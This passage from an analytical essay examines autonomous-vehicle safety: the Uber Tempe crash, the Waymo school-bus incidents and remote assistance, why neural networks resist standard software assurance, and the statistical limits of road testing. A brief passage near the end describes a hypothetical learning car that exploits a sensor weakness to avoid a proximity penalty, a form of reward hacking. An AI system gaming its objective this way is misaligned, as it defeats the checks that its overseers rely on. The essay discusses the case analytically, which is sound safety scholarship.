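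The operator had completed the same loop 73 times with the system driving, had no reprimands and had received a performance award, so one employee's carelessness is not an adequate explanation. Alexander and colleagues describe similar conditions in nuclear and chemical control rooms, where staff struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods and then suddenly have to intervene with little practice. They expected this problem to affect people who supervise autonomous vehicles more than pilots or air traffic controllers, whose work keeps them involved.

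Better software can make the human backup worse, because an operator who rarely has to intervene has less reason to watch. Analysts therefore cannot treat software failure and operator failure as independent in a fault tree.

Uber had weakened two other safeguards. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, left Volvo's braking on and brought back the second operator.

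### Advice from another city

Robotaxi companies have removed the driver from the car but keep staff elsewhere to help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistance agents do not continuously monitor the cars. They answer a car's questions, and the car can use or reject their advice. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a special team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle.

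With this arrangement, nobody has to watch a machine that nearly always works. However, the agent joins partway through an event, and only if the car's software detects that it needs help. The software in Tempe would not have requested help for most of the last six seconds before the crash, because it did not predict a collision.

A company also has to plan for times when an agent does not answer. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe in that case, for example by pulling off the freeway. The requirement is sensible, although the suspected loss of communication in Wuhan shows why it matters where a vehicle stops.

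Outsiders cannot tell how much the cars rely on remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, covers an inquiry into seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their remote agents intervene. All seven said their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

An incident in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on that assurance. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, with red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No",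 and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans, and there was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received an outdated picture, but neither explanation looks strong. Waymo's overseas agents, about half the total, need only a local licence, but this agent worked in Michigan. A picture that was a fraction of a second old should have led to the same answer, because the typical one-way delay to Waymo's American centres is about 150 milliseconds and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

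The incident also shows that a car cannot be relied on to reject all bad advice. A car can reject a suggestion to drive into a wall because its sensors detect the wall. In Austin, the car asked whether the signals were active, presumably because its software could not tell, so it had little basis for overruling the agent. One remedy would be for the car to stay where it is unless two agents independently answer "No", since waiting behind a school bus usually takes a minute or so, while passing one could kill a child.

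### A recall for a different fault

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, but for another reason. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, its cars have features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and moved off. The features were already in the software and had not caused this behaviour before, so engineers who checked only the new prediction method could have missed the problem.

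Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. By then, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations. Five came after Waymo reassured the district about its updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

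Even if the update had worked perfectly, it might not have prevented the January incident, in which the car waited and then received a wrong answer. NHTSA had already identified remote assistance as a possible issue. Forty days before the incident, it sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asking what role Waymo's agents played around stopped school buses and what criteria a car or an agent used to decide that the car could proceed.

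The incidents continued. NTSB lists one on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished its update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

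Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

Waymo's broader defence is that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, it said that none of the events had led to a collision and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. The comparison is easy to believe, given the five drivers who passed the bus on 12 January.

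But a count of violations means little without the number of times Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus. Waymo's cars had at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January. Suppose they commit 25 a year and human drivers commit 10,000. Waymo's rate is lower only if its cars account for more than about one in 400 of all encounters with stopped buses. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters, and Waymo's claim can't be checked without it.

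### Fewer tired drivers

The case for replacing human drivers is still strong. Software does not drink, fall asleep or watch television on a phone, and the death in Tempe is partly an argument for no longer relying on distracted people. Waymo says that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer. The figures do not show how much of the gain comes from removing fatigue, distraction and impairment rather than from better sensors or more cautious driving.

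A school district can reasonably object to a new danger near its buses even when total injuries are falling. Koopman and Widen give the extreme case of a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, which many people would reject.

Alexander and colleagues warn designers against counting the same safety gain more than once. A vehicle without a crew puts fewer people at risk, so its designers could accept a less reliable component and still match the overall safety of a crewed vehicle. If they also use that gain to justify less supervision and a less rigorous safety process, the vehicle ends up more dangerous than the one it replaced.

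Remote assistance staff can get tired or distracted, just as drivers can. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts. Interiano describes training on fatigue, time off for tired staff, and limits on personal devices at the desk. These are good precautions, and they are needed because removing the driver does not remove human error.

### Who keeps the car within its limits?

In Tempe, Uber split the job of keeping the car within its operational design domain between the software and the operator. The software would not engage away from a mapped route, but Uber relied on the operator to avoid heavy rain and snow.

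Without an operator, the software has to do the whole job. Koopman and Widen think recognising when conditions have gone beyond the limits is even harder than making a safe stop. For example, software trained on too few pictures of people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker who is directing traffic. Nothing would then trigger a stop or a request for help, because the software would not have detected anything unusual.

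People sometimes enforce the limit from outside after the cars fail to. In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. A company committee reviewed six incidents in late April and met again in May after finding seven more, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). Waymo then restricted freeway driving while engineers worked on a fix. A driver can obey a closure sign immediately. This process took weeks, but the restriction then applied to the whole fleet.

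Other limits are much easier to enforce. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo could have enforced that rule with a clock, without the cars having to recognise a bus, and the rule would have prevented the incident at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined. Its reluctance is understandable, because the restriction would have suspended service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. But Waymo kept the cars running at the busiest times for school buses while relying on a remedy that had been in place for only a few weeks.

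### Who answers for a machine that operates itself?

Organisations often divide safety into two responsibilities, providing safe equipment and using it safely. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Royal Navy does this through duty holders, who are accountable for safety. One statement certifies that equipment is "safe to operate", and another declares that trained people will "operate safely". Together they form the safety case. For a handgun, records of design, calibration and maintenance support the first statement, and the soldier's training in when to pull the trigger supports the second.

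The two statements converge as a weapon takes over more of the soldier's decisions. If the weapon's software decides when to fire, evidence about the equipment must also cover judgement. Spayne and colleagues propose a method for certifying that such a weapon is "safe to operate itself safely".

The school bus incident suggests why a civil operator might also want a merged statement. One manager could have correctly certified that the car would stop for a bus and ask for help when unsure, and another could have correctly declared that the agents had completed their training. The car would still have passed the bus, because neither manager had to consider what the car should do if an agent gave it a wrong answer.

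Merging the statements removes a safeguard, since two signatures give two people the chance to object. A soldier can also refuse to use a weapon that seems unsafe, but an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to refuse. At Waymo, one internal committee ordered the school bus update, and a separate safety board decided on the recall after considering how often human drivers pass school buses. Both bodies belong to the company that designs the system and runs the service, so an outside objection has to come from a regulator, an investigator or, in Austin, a school district.

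A person on board can also be blamed for equipment they had little chance of controlling. Koopman and Widen call this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB listed the operator's distraction first but also traced the accident to Uber's safety culture, and it recommended that the company finish setting up a safety management system. Without an operator on board, investigators have to start with the people who approved the design, set its limits and trained the remote staff.

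## Why do machine-learned components resist accepted software assurance?

A brake pad wears out at a measurable rate, but a program's mistakes are present from the day it enters service, so engineers gain confidence in software mainly through the way they develop it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) write in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that ISO 26262 rests on the principle that enough rigour in development will reduce the risk from software failures to an acceptable level.

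This works reasonably well for programs that people write line by line, but much less well for neural networks, such as the ones that find pedestrians in camera pictures. A neural network is a long formula that can have many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answer for most of a large set of example pictures.

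### Requirements, tests and coverage

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, is the clearest example of the accepted reasoning. Developers grade the software by the worst effect its failure could have. They write requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. This two-way traceability lets an assessor find the code and tests for a requirement, or the requirement behind a line of code, and treat any line without a requirement as suspect.

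The tests come from the requirements. Developers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. If the tests never reach a line, usually a test or a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. Coverage therefore checks the requirements and the tests as well as the code.

Stricter grades require more thorough test coverage. If a failure would be "major", the tests must execute every statement. If it would be "hazardous", the tests must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. If it would be "catastrophic", developers need modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

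Suppose the requirement is to brake if there is an obstacle ahead and the car is moving. That decision has two conditions and four possible tests:

| Test | Obstacle ahead | Car moving | Correct result | Result if the programmer wrote "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Brake | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | Do not brake | Brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | Do not brake | Brake |
| 4 | No | No | Do not brake | Do not brake |

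Test 1 is enough to execute the braking statement. Tests 1 and 4 produce both outcomes of the decision, but they would not catch a programmer writing "or" instead of "and". MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, and tests 1 and 3 only in the movement, so each pair isolates one condition. Tests 2 and 3 would also catch the "or" mistake. The number of tests stays manageable as decisions grow, because ten independent conditions need as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

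People also review the code, and static analysis tools check it for errors such as division by zero without running it. None of these steps can make up for a bad requirement, but together they give good grounds for believing that the program does what its requirements describe and little else.

### A detector with full coverage and a wrong answer

The top-level requirement that a pedestrian detector must detect pedestrians is easy to write, but the more detailed requirements beneath it are hard to specify. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, cite evidence that people cannot fully define human categories such as "pedestrian" by rules and also need examples. A developer can write some rules, such as discarding any detection taller than nine feet because pedestrians are shorter than that. But no list of such rules would be enough to recognise everyone on a street,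 including a person in a wheelchair.

Developers therefore use labelled pictures in place of the detailed requirements. Unlike a requirement, which applies to every input it describes, including ones nobody has met yet, a set of pictures covers only the pictures in it. The set may contain few dangerous situations because they are rare on the road.

Traceability is the next step to fail. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report reissued as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explains why. In ordinary software, engineers design a protection against each risk and can check each one separately. But in a neural network trained to detect people, adding pictures of wheelchair users to the training set changes weights that the network also uses to detect everyone else. Engineers can't trace the wheelchair requirement to particular weights, and the new pictures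 may weaken the protection that earlier pictures gave against another risk.

Coverage can then be complete while the behaviour is wrong. Imagine a tiny detector that knows only an object's height and width in metres. Training on standing adults and street furniture has given it two weights, and it reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero:

| Object | Height | Width | Score: 2 × height − 3 × width | Answer |
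|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | Pedestrian |
| Litter bin | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | Not a pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user, from the side | 1.3 | 1.1 | −0.7 | Not a pedestrian |

The program has one decision with one condition, so testing it on the adult and the bin achieves full MC/DC. The detector passes both tests but still misses the wheelchair user. A real network's code is also easy to cover. It consists mostly of loops that multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero, and a single picture can exercise all of them. Coverage works for ordinary software because the structure of the code roughly follows the structure of the problem, whereas in a network the same few lines of code handle every kind of pedestrian.

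A reviewer could find the fault in the tiny detector by noticing that the formula penalises width. A network with millions of weights has no such formula to read. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a readable network would be valuable even without a specification, because every reviewer is an expert on what pedestrians look like and could recognise bad logic. Tools that explain individual decisions help in development and accident investigation, but Alexander and colleagues point out that nobody could inspect enough explanations to gain confidence in the network's behaviour as a whole. Khlaaf traces the difficulty to training, because engineers design the learning process but this does not determine what the network learns.

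### How many techniques still apply?

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found 75 techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units, the level at which a team would most naturally use a neural network. About 40% of those 34 make no sense for a learned component.

That figure exaggerates the loss, because some of the 14 are coding style rules, such as not using one variable name for several purposes. A network has no variable names, so it can't break that rule. Other techniques carry over well. For example, engineers can inject faults into a network by cutting connections or changing weights at random. But the highly recommended techniques that carry over directly are mostly those for the lower integrity levels, where less depends on them.

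The later study by Salay and Czarnecki is more informative because it separates two causes. They count 83 methods and give a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one. They calculate what share of the total weight remains if engineers have no specification, or if they have one but cannot interpret the network. Here "verification" means checking the design and code against the specification through methods such as inspection, and "testing" means running the software. The last row of the table below follows from the two rows above it.

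| Situation | Verification that survives | Testing that survives |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable network | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable network | 26% | 97% |
| Neither | 0–26% | 49–52% |

Most pedestrian detectors belong in the last row, which covers components with neither a specification nor a readable network. Any method that remains usable for them must also be counted in both of the other rows, so the last row's share can't exceed the smaller of the other two. For testing, that share is at least 49%, because 52% of the weight remains without a specification and an unreadable network removes at most 3 percentage points more.

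A team can therefore still use about half of its testing methods and at most a quarter of its verification methods for a machine-learned component. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of which methods apply, and both studies predate the second edition of ISO 26262. A method that applies may also be much less effective than it is for conventional software, as the coverage example shows.

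### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard, was still current when voting on its replacement closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition neither recommends AI nor advises against it at SIL 1, the lowest integrity level, and lists it as "not recommended" at every higher level. A developer can still use a "not recommended" technique after justifying it to the assessor.

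The rule also seems to cover only AI that corrects faults in a running system, so a network that detects pedestrians may not fall under it. TR 5469 gives the entry's name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and the entry is in a table of architectural techniques that also includes error-detecting codes. Perez Cerrolaza (2023) takes the broader view that the standards advise against AI techniques in safety-critical systems generally. Even if the narrower reading is right, the developer gains little, because the ordinary requirements for traceability, coding standards and coverage still apply.

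TR 5469 goes through those requirements one technique at a time, mainly distinguishing the libraries that run a network from the trained network itself. Coding standards and restrictions on the programming language suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the network. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known adequate methods. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

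The third edition of IEC 61508 will probably use these classes. The draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers Class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. One part of that document was still a draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, doubt that new tables of techniques for networks, graded by integrity level like the old ones, would solve the problem. The new techniques would have to be as effective as the old ones at the same level, but the standards never state how effective the old ones are. Adler and Klaes also compare error rates. A SIL 4 safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, while networks for common classification tasks typically get between one answer in ten and one in 1,000 wrong, so even the best of these networks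 have an error rate ten times the limit.

The comparison is a little unfair to networks. As Adler and Klaes themselves explain, the standards apply the numerical targets to random hardware faults and not to software, so nobody has shown that conventional programs meet them either. A car also takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, so it can recover from a mistake in one picture unless the cause, such as unusual clothing, is present in all of them.

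### When the world stops matching the training pictures

An ordinary program can become unsafe when its surroundings change, but engineers can often tell from the requirements which changes matter. With a network, they have to ask whether the new inputs still resemble the training data. Alexander and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distribution shift:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
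|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The city introduces a new street light that gives pictures a different colour |
| Prior probability shift | How common each correct answer is | The car moves from town streets to a motorway |
| Concept shift | Which answer is correct for a given input | A factory machine gets faster, so a distance that used to be safe for a worker no longer is |

Prior probability shift is the least intuitive because the network can remain exactly as accurate as before. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians and mistakes 1% of other objects for pedestrians. In town, one object in five is a pedestrian, so 1,000 objects produce 180 correct detections and eight false alarms. On a motorway, one object in 1,000 is a pedestrian, so 10,000 objects produce nine correct detections and about 100 false alarms. A detection is right 96% of the time in town and 8% of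 the time on the motorway, so braking hard for every detection would be reasonable in town but dangerous on the motorway.

Alexander and colleagues propose that operating data should be statistically indistinguishable from the data used to train and test the network. This aim is sensible, but it provides only a weak guarantee because a statistical test can easily miss a rare change. If one picture in 1,000 shows something new, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 500 contains no such picture.

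Concept shift is even harder to detect because the inputs may look unchanged. Detecting it requires knowing the correct answers, which can arrive late. In the medical scanner example, the hospital may learn that an all-clear was wrong only when the patient comes back with symptoms.

### Tiny changes that reverse an answer

An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully chosen change that makes a network give a very different answer. The change may be invisible to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2015 how many tiny changes can add up. Take a simplified network that multiplies each of a million pixels by a weight of 0.001, positive or negative, and adds the results. Changing one pixel by 1% of its range moves the score by 0.00001. If an attacker changes every pixel in whichever direction raises the score, the total change is

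1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10.

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.01. The deliberate change moves it about 1,000 times as far, even though the two pictures may look equally normal. A network can therefore pass every test with noisy pictures and still fail on a picture that looks cleaner.

Attackers can mislead a network without access to the computer it runs on. Researchers have done so with stickers on real objects, and an attack designed for one network often works on another. Training on adversarial examples helps, but TR 5469 describes two other published defences, MagNet and Defense-GAN, that researchers later defeated in some scenarios.

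A vandal could also cover a road sign with a bag, so stickers may add little to the total risk on the road. The more serious consequence is for testing, because a correct answer on one picture is weak evidence about another that looks the same to an examiner. A driving examiner assumes that a person who passes will handle similar streets in a similar way. Alexander and colleagues reject assuring an autonomous system in the same way as a person, through training courses and examinations, because networks generalise from their training differently from people.

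### Unqualified tools for training

Developers train neural networks with ready-made software libraries such as TensorFlow. In 2018, Alexander and colleagues found no high-integrity library for neural networks. They considered this a gap in the market that companies could fill, as companies had done with certified operating systems.

Certified tools now cover part of the process. According to TR 5469, developers can train a network in TensorFlow and then convert it to run on TensorRT, which is certified. The certification covers the software that runs the network in the vehicle, but not TensorFlow, which set its weights.

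Engineers usually manage an unqualified tool by checking its output. They can compare a compiled program with its source code, but they have no independent set of correct weights to compare with a trained network. Khlaaf cites a real-world failure of this kind of software, in which a program produced an invalid number, "NaN" (not a number), and caused uncontrolled acceleration. The contents list of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) shows that the draft third edition of IEC 61508-3 includes a mandatory annex on confidence in offline support tools. A training library seems to fit that description.

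### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range, which no finite number of tests can do. It suits many networks because each neuron simply passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the "on" neurons are known, the network becomes a linear formula that a solver can check. Verification is difficult because *n* neurons can have up to 2^*n* on-off patterns.

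Alexander and colleagues pointed to Reluplex, a method that Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It avoids examining most of the patterns. Katz and colleagues applied it to networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and therefore up to about 10^90 patterns. The networks' five inputs included the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could specify meaningful properties, such as what the network should advise when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

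Research tools have since handled image networks with more than 100 million weights, but for a more limited property. They can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer for one picture, which rules out some adversarial examples close to it. The proof doesn't show whether the original answer was correct or how the network will respond to a pedestrian in a different picture.

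Formal verification requires somebody to state the property first, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so faster solvers will not remove this limit. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in the standards, which engineers could not yet translate from prose into specifications that a tool could check. Khlaaf's statement that formal verification does not transfer to learned models is nearly true for a pedestrian detector, but too strong for a small network with meaningful inputs.

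### Coverage measures made for networks

If code coverage reveals so little, testers could measure coverage of the network instead. Alexander and colleagues mention that Tian and colleagues examine which neurons the tests activate. Other measures concern the inputs. One identifies the largest region of possible inputs that contains no test, and another, situation coverage, counts how many kinds of situation the tests include.

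A low score on any of these measures is useful because it shows that the tests have left something out. A high score is much harder to interpret. A picture of a wheelchair user may activate the same neurons as the other test pictures but in a new combination, so the tests can cover every neuron and still miss this case. The largest region of possible pictures with no tests in it probably contains only random dots that no camera will ever produce. Situation coverage is closer to what matters on the road, but somebody has to list the situations, which brings back the problem of hazards that nobody thought of.

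Neuron coverage also doesn't direct engineers to missing tests or requirements, because an inactive neuron has no requirement attached to it. Structural coverage is valuable in DO-178C because an untested line of code does prompt engineers to look for them.

In April 2026, the European committee for railway software still could not confidently expect existing or emerging techniques to solve four problems, including the verification of trained software, according to its draft amendment to the standard EN 50716, listed by iTeh. The committee included verification because nobody can know what coverage the tests have achieved or make up for this with static analysis.

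### A conventional monitor around a learned part

Another approach is to accept that the network will make mistakes and surround it with software that engineers can verify. This software, called a monitor, overrides any network output that breaks a fixed rule. For example, a learned planner might choose the car's speed while a conventional program uses radar to make sure the car can always stop before the nearest obstacle. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki describe a "safety envelope" of behaviours known to be safe, from which the learned component may choose.

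Because the monitor is an ordinary program, developers can write requirements for it, trace them to the code and test it to MC/DC. They can then argue that the system satisfies the monitor's rule whatever the network does, provided the sensors are accurate and the brakes work. This is a much stronger claim than any they could make about the network alone.

A monitor can support a safety claim only about the rule it enforces. It can enforce a stopping distance, but to catch a pedestrian the learned component missed, it needs its own way of detecting pedestrians, and radar may not distinguish a person from a signpost. Alexander and colleagues add that it is difficult to design a monitor that guarantees anything useful while leaving the autonomous system enough freedom. A rule strict enough to prevent every collision might keep the car from entering a busy roundabout.

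Developers can also use a second network as the check. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and raise a false alarm for one in 100 other objects, and their mistakes are independent. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, it misses only one pedestrian in 10,000, but false alarms nearly double, from 100 to 199 per 10,000 other objects. The reduction in missed pedestrians will be smaller if the two networks learned from similar pictures. False alarms matter too, and Uber held back emergency braking in Tempe because it feared them.

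### What developers reported doing

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 110 people who had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering. The answers give some idea of how developers checked autonomous systems, but they date from spring 2019, and many of the samples are small because respondents could skip questions.

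| Finding | Sample |
|---|---|
| 45% worked on software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous | 97 people |
| 12% of autonomous components used machine learning | 58 components |
| 63% of components had requirements as detailed as those for other software | 51 components |
| 56% specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions | 32 people |
| 24% said their system had gone through certification | 41 people |

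The most common way to monitor a component in operation, with 29% of the answers from 34 people, was to check whether its variables stayed within expected ranges. This check is useful, but a network can miss a pedestrian while all its values are within range.

The survey is weak evidence about machine learning, because only about seven of its 58 components (12%) used it. Space projects were also the largest group, at 40% of respondents, compared with 9% for cars. The survey is more useful as a baseline, because most of the components used rules, planning or statistics, and developers could have applied much of accepted practice to them. Even so, 22% of those who answered said they did not specifically verify the autonomous functions.

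### The SASWG's three horizons, eight years later

Writing on behalf of the SASWG in 2018, Alexander and colleagues sorted the problems of autonomous systems into three "horizons". Some seemed close to a solution, some had no clear solution, and some might have no solution at all. The table compares that assessment with the position in 2025 and 2026.

| Problem | View in 2018 | Position in 2025–2026 |
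|---|---|---|
| Detecting that operating data no longer match the training data | Nearly solved | Many methods exist, but rare changes and concept shift remain difficult |
| Having people check a sample of decisions | Nearly solved | Practical, if the people are right |
| Keeping an advisory system merely advisory | Nearly solved | Unsolved where the recipient cannot check the advice |
| Verifying a network trained before use | Unclear | Still unclear, according to the railway committee |
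| High-integrity libraries | Unclear | Available for running networks, but not generally for training them |
| Making sure a driver is ready to take over | Unclear | Still a problem in cars with drivers; robotaxis avoid it |
| Measuring how thoroughly tests cover a network | Unclear | Several measures, but no accepted threshold |
| Systems that keep learning in service | Perhaps unsolvable | TR 5469 keeps them away from safety functions |
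| Dangers nobody has thought of | Perhaps unsolvable | Unsolved |
| Interaction between separately designed systems | Perhaps unsolvable | Little evidence from real accidents |
| New types of hardware | Perhaps unsolvable | Aviation has guidance on multi-core processors; specialised AI chips are harder |

The SASWG was probably too optimistic about advisory systems. Alexander and colleagues wrote that advice is only advisory if the person receiving it has an independent way to check it. They had in mind a machine advising a person, but the same condition applies when a person advises a machine. The Waymo car that sent a query about the school bus in Austin had no independent way to check the answer.

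A system that learns in service might find a way to score well without doing its job. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki imagine a car that is penalized for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is. Standards writers have avoided this problem. TR 5469 classifies learning during operation as acceptable only where the AI cannot affect a safety function. This restriction is prudent, and it also means that nobody has to offer a convincing safety argument for such systems yet.

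Alexander and colleagues expected that to deploy "anything of note" safely, society would have to solve problems in the second group as well as the first. Waymo and other companies now run robotaxi services on public roads, although most of the second group remains unsolved. Either these services lack adequate grounds for confidence in their safety, or their operators have found grounds that do not depend on accepted software assurance. The companies rely mainly on testing and their record on the road.

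## Can testing and operating experience replace prior analysis?

A company that cannot use its software's design to show that a car is safe can still drive the car and count the crashes. It doesn't need to define a pedestrian or interpret a neural network's weights to do this, but it does need to drive a great deal, because the accidents that matter most are rare.

### How many miles without a death?

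Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at an unknown rate of *r* per mile, and each mile is an independent trial. The chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*rn*). A sceptic can ask how high *r* would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

After a million miles without a fatal crash, a sceptic can be 95% confident that the rate of fatal crashes is below three per million miles. The true rate may be far lower.

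In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the human rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, which puts the required distance between 273 million miles at the lowest rate and 214 million at the highest.

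Passing the test would show only that the fleet was no worse than average. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at that rate.

In aviation, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is no more than one in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA analyzed a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies of such a system running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

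Kalra and Paddock's argument was therefore not new. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that they cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, whose work on aerospace software came almost 25 years earlier. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

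### Fixing faults as they appear

Developers repair the faults they find, so the latest version of a program should fail less often than its record suggests. Butler and Finelli tested this expectation on data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program still failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

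If the trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the program to the level in the aviation example. But each successive bug is harder to find because it causes failures less often, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a similar objection about self-driving cars in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). If risk has a "heavy tail", a large share of it comes from a huge number of very rare hazards. Driving the cars and fixing each failure may then never make them acceptably safe.

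In one imaginary city, cars meet 100 kinds of hazard, each once per million miles. In another, they meet 10,000 kinds, each once per 100 million miles. The chance that a fleet has not met a particular kind of hazard after *n* miles is e^(−*n*/*m*), where *m* is the average number of miles between encounters.

| | 100 commoner kinds | 10,000 rarer kinds |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard of any kind | Every 10,000 miles | Every 10,000 miles |
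| Kinds met after 10 million miles | Almost certainly all 100 | About 950 |
| Kinds not yet met | Almost certainly none | About 9,050 |
| A hazard of a kind not yet met | Every 220 million miles | Every 11,000 miles |

The two cities look equally dangerous at first. If developers perfectly fix each kind of hazard the first time a car meets it, then after ten million miles the first city will be about 22,000 times safer and the second only about 10% safer.

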